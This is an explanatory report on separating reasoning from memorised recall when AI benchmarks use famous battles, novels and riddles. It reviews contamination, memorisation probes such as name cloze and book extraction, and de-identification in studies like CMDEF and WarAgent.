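# Separating reasoning from recall when AI evaluations use famous history, stories and puzzles

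## Why a correct answer about a famous case is hard to interpret

Language models are computer programs that learn to write by training on enormous amounts of text. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Many reasoning benchmarks use famous material, such as historical battles, novels, television series, detective stories and classic riddles. A famous battle, for example, comes with detailed facts and a settled result, so researchers don't have to invent them. But the model has very probably read about the battle and its result. A correct answer may therefore come from memory, reasoning or both, and it receives the same score in each case. Researchers have tried several ways to distinguish recall from reasoning, most of which involve altering the famous material and checking whether the model's answers change as they should.

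On 13 September 1943, German forces attacked the Allied beachhead at Salerno, in southern Italy, and came close to breaking it. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) uses this battle as one of ten test scenarios for language models. A scenario of this kind lists the units on each side, the terrain, the weak points and what each side must do to win. The model names a winner and explains the choice. The Allies held the beachhead, so a model that answers that the defenders will hold is correct.

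An analyst could reach that answer from the position alone, by weighing the attackers' numbers against the river in front of them and the artillery behind it. A model could also reach it by matching "Salerno" and "September 1943" to any history of the Italian campaign. Doumanas and colleagues describe this problem as confounding, the term in causal inference for when an outside factor distorts the relationship under study. They want to know how the answer depends on forces, terrain and objectives, but a model that knows about the real battle can answer without considering any of them. Adding more battles of the same kind would not help. For forecasts of past events, there is a formal proof that the results alone cannot separate skill from memory.

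Asking a model for its reasons is of limited help, because histories of the campaign contain reasons as well as results. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that evaluators should judge the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. One of the two properties they want checked is faithfulness, roughly whether the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. This is the hard part to check with a famous battle, because the model could have either worked out a sound explanation of why the Allies held or paraphrased one from a textbook.

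The ambiguity is easy to overlook. *BattleAgent* (2024) describes a simulation in which language models re-enact the battles of Crécy and Agincourt, and compares the simulated casualties with the historical ones. With all three models tested, the French suffered a higher casualty rate than the English, in line with the records, and *BattleAgent* presents such agreement as a sign of accuracy. A good simulation would produce that agreement, but so would a model that had merely read about Agincourt. Tests of this type remain in use. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decision-making, describes wargames about historical causes as one of the two main tracks in its field.

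### What training leaves in a model

In the first and largest stage of training, the model reads part of a document, usually a web page or a book, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023, *SoK*). Each prediction adjusts the numerical weights that make up the model. A model that has absorbed who won at Salerno will predict the next sentence of a campaign history better than one that hasn't, so training favours absorbing the result even though nobody instructs the model to learn it. Later stages use sample answers and human ratings to shape how the model responds to requests.

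In this report, *recall* means producing an answer by retrieving exact wording, a known outcome or a known solution seen in training. *Reasoning* means deriving the answer from the facts in the prompt, so that the answer changes when the relevant facts change. *Contamination* means that the training data contains a test item, its answer or its source.

Nwadike and colleagues define these terms differently. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts that connects the question to the answer. They use "memorization" only for near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, and put learned associations that survive a change of wording in a separate class, "comprehension". A model that can state in its own words that the Allies held at Salerno would be showing comprehension under their scheme, but recall under the definitions above. They also separate two kinds of contamination.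 In test-data contamination, the training data includes the test questions or near-copies of them. In task contamination, it includes only other questions of the same type. In their example from school mathematics, a model that has seen three problems of one type may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by habit.

Defining reasoning in terms of changing facts is practical because a tester can apply the definition from outside the model, by changing the facts. A single correct answer is not enough, because, as Hartmann and colleagues state, a correct reply to a factual question does not reveal its origin. In their example, the training data says that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X, but never says where A studies. A model that answers "X" when asked where A studies may have combined the two facts. If the data had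 also said where A studies, the model could have retrieved the same answer. In principle, one could train a second model on the same data without the relevant record and compare the two. That is at least conceivable for a private phone number, but for Salerno one would have to remove every text that mentions how the battle ended.

Not all recall is a fault. A model also learns from training that crossing a river under fire is dangerous, and any competent officer knows this. Doumanas and colleagues want to keep that kind of general military knowledge but exclude knowledge of this particular battle.

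### Wording, outcome and solution pattern

A model may have stored up to three things about a famous case. One such case is the puzzle of the farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others.

The first is the exact wording, which lets the model continue the puzzle's text from its opening. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the usual test: split a training passage in two, supply the first half, and check whether the model reproduces the second exactly. Models need repeated exposure to store a text this way, and famous texts are repeated often enough in training data. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training a family of open models on data with planted sequences, and found that the models memorised a sequence word for word only after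 a non-trivial number of repeats.

The second is the outcome, such as the winner of a battle, the murderer in a detective story, or the fact that the goat goes first and the job takes seven crossings in the river puzzle. A model can recall the outcome without the wording. *FictionalQA* reports that models very often learn a fact without memorising word for word any document that contains it. So a model that fails to recite a passage about Salerno may still be able to name the winner.

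The third is the solution pattern, here the trick of bringing a passenger back halfway through. A model that has memorised it can solve the same puzzle with a fox, a hen and a sack of grain, even though the old wording and answer no longer fit. Recall is hard to separate from reasoning here, because using the pattern requires the model to match the fox to the wolf. Hartmann and colleagues likewise treat verbatim text, facts, and "ideas and algorithms" as separate kinds of memorised information. They concede that there is no clear boundary between memorising and generalising, and nobody seems to have found one since.

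An older distinction from psychology partly applies here. Fuzzy-trace theory, associated with Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, holds that people separately store a verbatim trace of an experience's details and a gist trace of its meaning. *Statistical Structures Underlying Quantum Mechanics and Social Science* illustrates the theory with a list of six words for animals and fruits. A person who later "remembers" the word *cat*, which was not on the list, has the gist right and the verbatim detail wrong. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) use the two terms for styles of recall in language models, without making any claim about the models' internal mechanisms.

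Recalling exact wording is verbatim memory, while recalling outcomes and solution patterns is closer to gist. Jiang and Ferraro study questions about fictional characters, where they want a model to use gist memory because a reader needs to bring some knowledge of a character to a new scene. But with a battle or a riddle, the gist may be the answer. Rewording the Salerno scenario would stop a model from answering correctly if it had only memorised a paragraph, but not if it had learned that the Allies held.

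### Why decontamination fails for famous sources

Developers try to keep test questions out of training data. The standard procedure, decontamination, looks for copies. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which documents a large multilingual training set, describes a typical version. Software cuts each benchmark question into overlapping runs of 8 to 13 tokens, indexes them, cuts every training document the same way, and removes whatever matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models, reports a search for matching runs of eight against 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. The paper adds that the method will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

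That limitation matters even for ordinary benchmarks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched training data for "semantic duplicates", texts that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Published decontamination procedures, rerun on the confirmed duplicates, removed few of them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues more broadly that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions can point a model to the right answer even after the original question has been removed.

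Famous sources are harder still to deal with, because there may be no duplicate to find. Somebody could write a new question about Salerno, in words that appear nowhere else, and its answer would still be in encyclopedias, memoirs, campaign histories and forum arguments. The same is true of questions about Agatha Christie's murderers and the farmer's goat. Thousands of texts retell the source without copying the test question, and a developer who deleted them all would also delete general knowledge that users expect a model to have. So we can learn almost nothing from a contamination rate of 0.026%, however accurate, about whether a model knows how a famous story ends. Removing the knowledge after training looks no easier. Huang and colleagues found that methods for making a model unlearn memorised text often fail to remove it and also damage the model. They attribute this to memorisation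 being closely tied to the model's general abilities.

*Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) tests models on the history paper of the *matura*, the Polish school-leaving exam. Past papers and official answers are online, so the study cannot rule out contamination, but it offers two pieces of indirect evidence against it. Scores vary only modestly from year to year, although the 2023 paper has been online longest, and models do worst on the hardest questions, about life in communist Poland, where memorised answers should have helped. This is decent evidence that models had not learned the answer sheets. It is much weaker evidence against recall of the underlying history, which was in books long before 2023 and is presumably covered less on the topics that models got wrong.

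### Recall can raise a score or lower it

Recall can lower a model's score as well as inflate it. Hartmann and colleagues note that memorised facts help a model answer questions but can also override information in the prompt.

Suppose an examiner rewrites the Salerno scenario so that the defenders have run out of shells and the attackers already hold the beach, but keeps the names and the date. The defenders should now lose. A model that answers "the Allies hold" because it recalls the real battle is wrong, and a model trained without any account of Salerno might do better.

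The same memory can therefore raise accuracy on the original version, hiding weak reasoning, and lower it on the edited version, hiding reasoning that would have been adequate on an unfamiliar problem. This makes it harder to interpret the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on their edited versions, in percentage points.

### Conflicting verdicts on models as historians

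Anyone deciding whether to trust a model with historical work soon faces this problem, because published scores differ widely. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compares five benchmarks of historical ability and asks why some suggest expert-level performance while others show severe failure. Performance falls sharply when questions are decontaminated, when they cover global rather than Western history, and when they require open-ended answers rather than multiple choice. Hutchinson concludes that models excel at recognising patterns but cannot yet reason historically. Hutchinson submitted the paper in November 2025, so this conclusion cannot cover models from the past year.

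When a model scores much lower on one benchmark than on another, it is hard to tell which difference between the benchmarks is responsible. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, presented by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues in 2024, draws its questions from Seshat, a databank that experts and research assistants have compiled on some 600 past societies. Each question concerns one feature of one society, such as whether it had writing. The model must choose among four answers: present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent, where "inferred" means that the evidence is only indirect. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the seven models tested, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The same model scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a widely used general benchmark.

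Both tests offer four options, so the multiple-choice format cannot explain the fifty-point gap. Geography is a doubtful explanation too, since Hauser and colleagues found performance fairly even across world regions, though weaker for Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. The most likely cause is that HiST-LLM asks about obscure things. This also makes it a poor test of reasoning, because a model mostly has to know already whether the evidence for some feature of an ancient society is direct or indirect, and can derive little from the question. The difference between a high score on schoolbook history and a low score on HiST-LLM's Seshat questions may therefore reflect how much the model can recall.

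Newer tests aim at reasoning more directly than HiST-LLM does. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the Chinese imperial examinations as the basis for a test of skills such as reasoning from evidence. They report that even the best of 18 models struggled with complex research questions. But the material is again specialised, so a poor result could reflect either the difficulty of the questions or the models' unfamiliarity with the subject.

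A cleaner approach is to change one aspect of a single famous item, or to leave the item unchanged and test separately for knowledge of its source. The main interventions differ in what they hold fixed.

| Intervention | What the tester changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition probe | Nothing in the item; a separate question asks what its source is | The whole item |
| De-identification | Names, dates, places and other clues to the source | The facts that determine the answer |
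| Restricting knowledge to a date | The instructions, which tell the model to ignore everything after that date | The event, its real names and its real outcome |
| Renaming characters | The names of people in a story | The plot, the dialogue and the answer, apart from the names |
| Answer-changing edit | One decisive detail, and with it the correct answer | Almost all of the familiar wording |
| Structure-preserving rewrite | The setting and the wording | The logic and the answer |

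## Testing whether a model already knows the source

The simplest way to test recognition is to show the model a passage and ask for the title of the work. Evaluators can also ask for a missing name, the next fifty words or the ending. Every test needs a baseline for lucky guesses, because a model that has never seen a story can still guess that the heroine's name is Mary or that the lovers end up together.

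### Naming the work

In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) gave models passages of about 65 tokens from 20 well-known English novels and asked for the title and author. The models had to guess for every passage, and an answer counted only if both were right, allowing for small differences in spelling. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the source of 92.3% of the English passages that contained a character's name. On passages from books published in 2024, which were probably not in the models' training data, average accuracy across models was 0.1%.

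That control may slightly understate how often a model is right by luck. A model cannot guess a title it has never seen, but it can answer "Pride and Prejudice" for any passage set in a Regency drawing room and sometimes be right. Excluding refusals to guess, most wrong answers in *OWL* named another popular book.

Character names also help a model identify the source. When Srivastava and colleagues masked the character's name, average accuracy on English passages fell from 63.8% to 33.6%. Anybody who has heard of Huckleberry Finn can place a passage that mentions him, so a correct title doesn't show that the model remembers the passage itself. The results on translated passages are stronger evidence of this. The team machine-translated the excerpts into six languages, including Sesotho and Tahitian, in which it could find no existing translation of any of the books. GPT-4o still named the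 source 69.4% of the time, although it had almost certainly never read those sentences.

This sensitivity is useful for a test built on a famous plot, because a model that has worked out the title can retrieve the ending even if it can't recite a line. Testers therefore also use this probe after changing the names in a story, to check whether the model still recognizes it.

### Filling in a masked name

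A cloze test removes a word from a text and asks the reader to supply it. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used this method to test which novels OpenAI's models knew. They collected 571 works of fiction from 1749 to 2020 and drew 100 passages from each. Every passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and no other names of people or places. They masked the name, told the model that it had seen the passage in training, and required a one-word guess. A book's score was the share of its 100 names that the model got right.

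GPT-4 identified Okonkwo, the hero of *Things Fall Apart*, from a passage in which somebody takes his family to the farm after heavy rain, with seed-yams, hoes and machetes, and the planting begins. A careful reader might guess that the setting is West Africa, but couldn't work out the character's name from the passage. One of the researchers tried to name the characters in the whole set from the passages alone and scored 0%. Answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, every time scored 0.6%.

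Against those baselines, GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter book and 72% on *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. The ChatGPT model of the time scored 82%, 43% and 11% on the same books. Scores on most books were far lower. GPT-4 averaged 24% on classics from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% on mystery and crime novels and 2% on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. The scores rose with a book's presence on the web. The rank correlation between scores and the number of Google results for sample phrases was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books.

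The figure for *Alice* probably overstates how much of the text GPT-4 had stored. Srivastava and colleagues point out that common names such as Alice were over-represented in the 2023 passages. Once a model has recognised Wonderland, "Alice" is a good guess for any gap. When they sampled names more evenly, GPT-4o scored 38.6% on their English passages, less than half its score for naming the book. On the 2024 books the models averaged 1.5%.

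Chang and colleagues also took the names most characteristic of the best-known tenth of books and an equal number from the least-known tenth. They counted how often each set appeared among the models' wrong guesses about the remaining books. Both models gave names from the memorised books nearly four times as often (log-odds ratios of 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4). The researchers conclude that information from memorised books "bleeds out into other narrative contexts", though part of the effect could arise because the names in famous English novels may be more common in English generally. Either way, an obscure story is an imperfect control, because a model may fill gaps with material from a famous story and be marked correct when the two happen to share a name.

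Two further experiments tested whether familiarity with a book changes performance on other tasks. In one, GPT-4 read a 250-word passage and estimated the year the book was first published. Its average error was 0.6 years for the best-known tenth of books and 14.5 years for the least-known tenth. In the other, it estimated how much time passes in the passage, which a reader has to work out from the text. Its estimates had a rank correlation with human annotations of 0.50 for the best-known tenth and 0.27 for the least-known, but the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. When Chang and colleagues compared the best-known and least-known fifths instead, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.46.

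Recognising the book helped greatly when the answer was a fact about the book, as with "Who won at Salerno?", but had no clear effect when the answer depended on reading the passage.

### Continuing the text word for word

The usual continuation test checks whether the model's single most likely continuation matches the original. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead measured the probability that the model would generate the original continuation.

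A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. With an open-weight model, whose numerical weights anyone can download, a tester can feed in the true text and read off the probability that the model gave to each true token in turn. For a 50-token prompt followed by a 50-token target, the probability of reproducing the target is the product

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Such products shrink quickly. If every token has a probability of 90%, the whole target has a probability of only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a target as extractable when p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They then moved the 100-token window through the book ten characters at a time. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside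 at least one extractable target.

To pass this test by luck, a model would have to guess fifty consecutive tokens correctly. To see how often that happens, the team ran Meta's Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one of them, a novel, only the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability above a ten-trillionth of one per cent. The team also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only extractable passages were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

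The main experiments covered 200 books and 14 models, and showed that averages are a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta had used to train it. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. Its coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel from the same collection, was below 0.4%, counting only passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing. Starting from part of the first line of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got the model to generate a near-exact copy of the whole book.

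Memorisation varied as much between models as between books. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% and 5.8% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Larger models generally memorised more, and newer Llama models memorised more than older ones of the same size. A tester therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, or even for the next version of the same model.

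Closed commercial models can store whole books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two complete novels almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and presented its results as a loose lower bound on what such models have memorised.

Exact matching misses a lot of text that a model remembers with small errors. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The most likely continuation from Llama 1 13B differed slightly from the book, so the usual test would not detect memorization. But the model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text, and at least a 36% chance of producing the exact text or one of two close variants. For some other passages, the probability rose from zero to over 85% when the researchers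 allowed for small differences.

### Predicting the ending and asking outright

A tester can also supply a story's title and set-up and ask how it ends. This is the most direct probe for evaluations that use famous plots, but also the hardest to score. Some endings are easy to guess, since a battle has two likely winners and a romance usually ends with the couple together. A model may also reason its way to the correct ending from the set-up, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it used reasoning or recall. The best evidence of memory is a detail that nothing in the set-up implies, such as the name of a character who has not yet appeared.

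The most direct test is to ask the model whether a scenario resembles a known event. Researchers do this with battles after removing the names. A "yes" alone is weak evidence, since any contested river crossing resembles some real battle. The answer becomes informative when the model has to name the event and the tester can compare that name with the true source. Asking the same question about invented battles would show how often the model wrongly reports a match. A "no" is harder to use, because the tester has only the model's answer and usually cannot inspect the training data.

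### The screening of stories in *ANIMASK*

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stops a story at 50 to 70% of its length, has language models play the characters from that point, and compares the result to the original continuation. A model that remembered the continuation could re-enact it, so the method requires stories that the models have not read.

Their forty stories were unlikely to be in training data. Twenty were English short stories published in magazines in 2026, and twenty were unpublished scripts for Chinese short dramas. The team ran five probes on each of the six models that would play the characters: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus.

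| Probe | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first 300 words | The identity of the work |
| Name cloze | A 50-word passage with one character's name masked | The name |
| Continuation | A 60-word extract | The exact words that follow |
| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the set-up | The ending |
| Title | The title, author and place of publication | Whether it knows the story |

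The continuation probe gives credit for partial matches. Its score depends on how many of the author's four-word sequences the model reproduces and on the length of the longest matching stretch.

The researchers kept a story only if no probe showed evidence that any of the six models knew the text. There were thirty combinations of probe and model per story, so some false alarms were inevitable, and they reviewed every flag by hand. They concluded that none came from memory. Some masked names were easy to guess. The drama scripts repeat a similar header at every scene, so a model could predict part of the next few lines without having read them. Other flags came from technical faults in the services that ran the models, and disappeared on a clean rerun. The researchers replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names, and the replacement passed every probe. They kept scripts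 whose endings the models had predicted by following the conventions of the genre.

These judgements are reasonable but subjective. The description of the screening doesn't give the number of flags, and a reviewer who expects models not to know an unpublished script will tend to find an innocent explanation for a flag. The choice of material probably did more than the probes to prevent recall. The author resolves the central conflict in 39 of the 40 originals, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. This difference is some indirect evidence that the models weren't re-enacting remembered plots.

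The same rule would exclude famous material such as *Hamlet*, which a model would recognise at the first probe. With famous sources, probes are better suited to ranking items by how well a model knows them, as *Speak, Memory* did, or to checking whether the model still recognises an altered version.

### Why a failed probe proves less than a successful one

When a model names an obscure source or fills in "Okonkwo" far more often than chance allows, it must have been trained on the work or on something written about it. However, a model can complete a text word for word without having been trained on that exact text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) examined texts that a model could complete in this way, and tested whether it still could after filters had removed them from the training data. About 40% of the texts remained completable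 when the filter caught only exact matches, and about 1% when it also caught approximate ones, so the model had presumably learned most of the remaining texts from near-copies. This matters in a dispute over whether a developer used a particular file, but hardly matters when testing whether a model knows how a detective story ends, because a near-copy also reveals the ending.

A failed probe shows only that the model did not recall the source with that probe and prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% from the same model with 800-token prompts. A tester who used only the short prompts would have missed most of what the model had stored.

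A model may also know the plot of a novel it cannot quote. In *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured several kinds of memory of popular copyrighted novels. To test quotation, they gave the model 200 words from a novel and counted how often its continuation closely matched the next 50. To test facts, they asked 589 short questions about the contents of 16 books and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. To test plot, they gave the model the beginning of a story based on an event in a novel, asked it to write an original story, and counted how many of the novel's main events and characters still appeared.

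GPT-4 Turbo passed the quotation test on only 0.4% of prompts but had the highest score for facts, at 41.9. Llama 3 8B quoted on 0.2% of prompts, yet 2.3% of its supposedly original stories reproduced more than the threshold of five events from the source. A tester who relied on quotation alone would have concluded that both models were largely unfamiliar with the books.

Developers' own precautions can produce the same false impression. The basic version of Llama 3 70B passed the quotation test on 10.5% of prompts and scored 40.0 for facts. In the version trained to follow instructions, quotation fell by 98%, to 0.2%, but the score for facts fell by only about a quarter, to 30.2. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that blocks the basic model from copying runs of words from the protected books. Quotation fell to 0.6% but the score for facts stayed at 40.0, so the filter made the model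 quote less without reducing its knowledge of the stories.

The choice of probe should depend on the evaluation question. If the answer is an outcome, such as the winner of a battle or the identity of a murderer, failure to continue the text is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. Failure to name the source or answer questions about the plot is stronger evidence, and failure on several different probes is stronger still. Even then, the model may recall the answer if the real test gives it a longer or more suggestive prompt. Passing a probe shows that the model could have recalled the answer, but doesn't show that it did.

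## Hiding the identity of historical battles and wars

The obvious way to stop a model from recognising Salerno is to remove the words that identify the battle. If this de-identification works, a model that names the right winner has either reasoned to the answer or guessed. The tester needs a way to check that it worked, and needs to avoid removing part of the problem along with the names.

### The CMDEF protocol

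Doumanas and colleagues set out a detailed protocol for hiding the identity of battles as part of their Causal Military Evaluation Framework (CMDEF). They adapted the framework's ten scenarios from free wargames on the website of GHQ, an American maker of military miniatures. The first line of a GHQ sheet can be enough to identify the battle. One sheet, on the Salerno landings (GHQ, 2010), opens with the date of the invasion and the Gulf of Salerno, and soon mentions General Mark Clark's 5th Army.

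To remove such clues, the researchers first gave each operation a deliberately misleading name. "Black Monday", the German attack of 13 September, became "Operation Granite Passage", which is meaningless but sounds as if it might belong to several real campaigns. They then replaced the nations with "Side A" and "Side B", deleted dates, places, armies and commanders, and reduced equipment and units to broad categories. They kept the balance of forces, the terrain and the conditions for victory. The table shows their examples, most of them clearly from the Salerno scenario.

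| Element | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Black Monday | Operation Granite Passage |
| Defenders | Americans | Side A (Defenders) |
| Attackers | Germans | Side B (Attackers) |
| Date and place | 13 September 1943; Salerno, Italy | Deleted |
| Armies | 5th Army, 10th Army | Deleted |
| Commanders | Clark, Montgomery, von Vietinghoff | Deleted |
| American tank | M4 Sherman | Medium Tank |
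| German tank | PzIVf2 | Medium Tank |
| Artillery | 158th Field Artillery Battalion | Artillery Battalion |
| German infantry | PanzerGrenadier Regiment | Infantry with transport |
| Balance of forces | 2:1 in the attackers' favour | Unchanged |
| Terrain | River, ford, brush | Unchanged |
| Victory condition | Move half the force off the map by turn 15 | Unchanged |

The opening prompt adds a second safeguard. It describes the two sides as unidentified and tells the model not to make historical assumptions.

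It is unclear how much of the original game survived. Doumanas and colleagues report in one passage that they removed turn structures and reinforcement schedules, and in another that they kept the 15 turns and the reinforcements that arrive on turn 7. The GHQ sheets are free online, so a model may have read the wargame as well as the history, and could use the turn count to recognize it.

### Models against officers

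Three models from early 2025 and six military officers answered the same questions about the same de-identified scenarios. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, and DeepSeek R1. Two of the officers were newly graduated second lieutenants, two were captains with about 15 years' service, and two were colonels with more than 32. The models and officers had to assess both sides, suggest opening moves, present a debate among advisers, respond to an unexpected event such as a supply failure, and explain how the battle ended.

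A separate team had drawn up a list of about 30 facts for each scenario before anyone saw the answers. Two annotators, who didn't know whether a person or a model had written an answer, marked which facts it stated. Three scores follow from this. Precision is the number of correct facts divided by the number of correct facts plus false statements. Recall, in the statistical sense, is the share of the listed facts that the answer included, and has nothing to do with memory. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

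F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On Salerno, o3 stated 26 of the 30 facts and made three false statements, which gives a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.88. These are the averages across all ten scenarios:

| Participant | Precision | Recall (statistical) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.874 |
| o3 | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.865 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
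| Second lieutenants | 0.903 and 0.913 | 0.809 and 0.795 | 0.849 and 0.847 |
| Captains | 0.895 and 0.923 | 0.835 and 0.869 | 0.860 and 0.893 |
| Colonels | 0.912 and 0.917 | 0.859 and 0.841 | 0.882 and 0.876 |

All nine participants also named the correct winner in all ten scenarios, so this question can't distinguish good analysts from poor ones, let alone reasoning from recall.

The F1 scores are more informative, but it isn't clear what they measure. The lists mix outcomes and later consequences with constraints of terrain and supply, and a participant could presumably copy some of those constraints from the scenario. o3 stated 26 historical facts about a battle it had supposedly not recognised. The most likely explanation is that most of these facts were in the scenario or followed from it, since the officers did about as well. However, the officers may also have recognised some of the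 battles, and Doumanas and colleagues describe a recognition check only for the models.

### Scenarios with no battle behind them

Doumanas and colleagues gave each scenario to each model and asked whether it resembled a known historical battle. None of the three models correctly identified any of the ten. The researchers conclude that the models were reasoning from the supplied facts and not recalling history.

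They describe all ten scenarios as historical battles. At least two never took place, and several others look like inventions too.

| Scenario | Setting | Was there a real battle? |
|---|---|---|
| Black Monday | Salerno, 1943 | Yes |
| Battle of the Barents Sea | Arctic convoy, 1942 | Yes |
| Throw at Stonne | German offensive in the west, 1940 | Yes |
| Saving Marshal Tito | Soviet troops against militias and NATO-backed paratroopers, 1969 | No |
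| The North German Plain | NATO against the Warsaw Pact, 1977 | No |
| Black, White and Red | Armoured assaults on Balkan towns, 1982 | Almost certainly not, as the region was at peace |
| Sahara | Regular and irregular forces in North Africa, 1996 | Probably not; no well-known battle fits |
| Between Two Fires | Defence of a humanitarian post in sub-Saharan Africa, 2005 | Probably not; no well-known battle fits |
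| Honey Ridge | American Civil War, 1863 | Probably not; no well-known battle has this name |
| Horn of Africa Flashpoint | Mechanised clash in East Africa, 1982 | Unclear; Ethiopia and Somalia did fight that year |

The paper's short descriptions do not make clear whether the last four scenarios used real or invented battles. For an invented battle, the check could only find that the model did not recognize it, because there was no correct name to give. Ten scenarios and three models make thirty recognition attempts, but only nine certainly involved a real battle. Zero successes in thirty independent attempts would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true recognition rate of up to about 10%. With zero successes in nine attempts, that limit is about 28%.

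The answers about Salerno were also closer than Doumanas and colleagues suggest when they say that the models placed the battles in entirely different eras and regions. The one response they show compares the Salerno scenario to several major river crossings of the Second World War, so the model identified the right war. A model could also benefit from memory without identifying the right battle. If it mistook the scenario for another crossing where the defenders held, it would name the correct winner by recalling the wrong event. A misleading title makes this kind of error more likely.

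The invented scenarios create a separate scoring problem. Doumanas and colleagues say that they compared the answers with what actually happened, but the 1977 battle on the North German Plain is fictional, and a wargame has no fixed winner until somebody plays it. The "correct" outcome for these scenarios presumably reflects what the GHQ material or the annotators treated as the natural result, so a perfect score means that every answer matched that expectation.

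A model cannot recall the outcome of a war that never took place, so the invented scenarios may be the best part of CMDEF. If the models had relied on history, they should have done better on the real battles. The paper gives separate scores only for Salerno, but the average for the other nine scenarios can be estimated from the overall averages if each scenario counts equally. Claude's F1 was 0.836 on Salerno and about 0.878 on the other nine. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.763 and about 0.811, while o3 scored 0.881 and about 0.863. These scores show no general advantage on the famous battle, though one battle is weak evidence and the lists of facts may differ in difficulty.

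### The fifth run and the missing control

Each model attempted every scenario five times, each in a fresh session, and the reported scores come only from the fifth attempt. Doumanas and colleagues give two conflicting reasons for using the fifth attempt. They first say they chose it because it consistently showed the most complete and coherent reasoning. They later say they had fixed the choice before the experiments, because earlier trials suggested that a model's reasoning stabilizes after the first few attempts.

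If the first account is right, the scores reflect the models' best attempts, and the comparison with officers is unfair. The second account would avoid that bias, but its rationale makes no sense, because a model that starts afresh has no memory of the previous four attempts and its fifth should be no steadier than its first. Reporting the average of all five attempts and the spread between them would have removed this ambiguity.

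A larger omission is that Doumanas and colleagues report no control run with the names restored and the same models, scenarios, prompts and scoring. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether hiding the names affected accuracy. The models might have scored just as well with "Salerno" at the top of the page. The control would have been unusually useful here because the study mixed real and invented battles. If names improved scores only on the real battles, that would be good evidence of recall, while an equal improvement on both would suggest that national labels carry useful military information.

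### Restoring the names in WarAgent

An older experiment did restore the names. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) used language models to simulate the great powers at the outbreak of the First World War. A separate agent played each country. Each agent was a copy of the model with its own instructions and a profile of its country's government, forces, resources, past conflicts, policy and public mood. The agents learned of an assassination and then, round by round, sent messages, formed alliances, mobilised and declared war.

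The disguise was thin. Britain, France and the German Empire kept their initials as "Country B", "Country F" and "Country G", and the published list of aliases leaves the United States under its own name. Alsace-Lorraine became "two iron mines" and the murdered archduke became a king. The profiles still described an island with large colonies and the strongest navy in the world. Hua and colleagues report no test of whether the models recognized the real history despite these changes.

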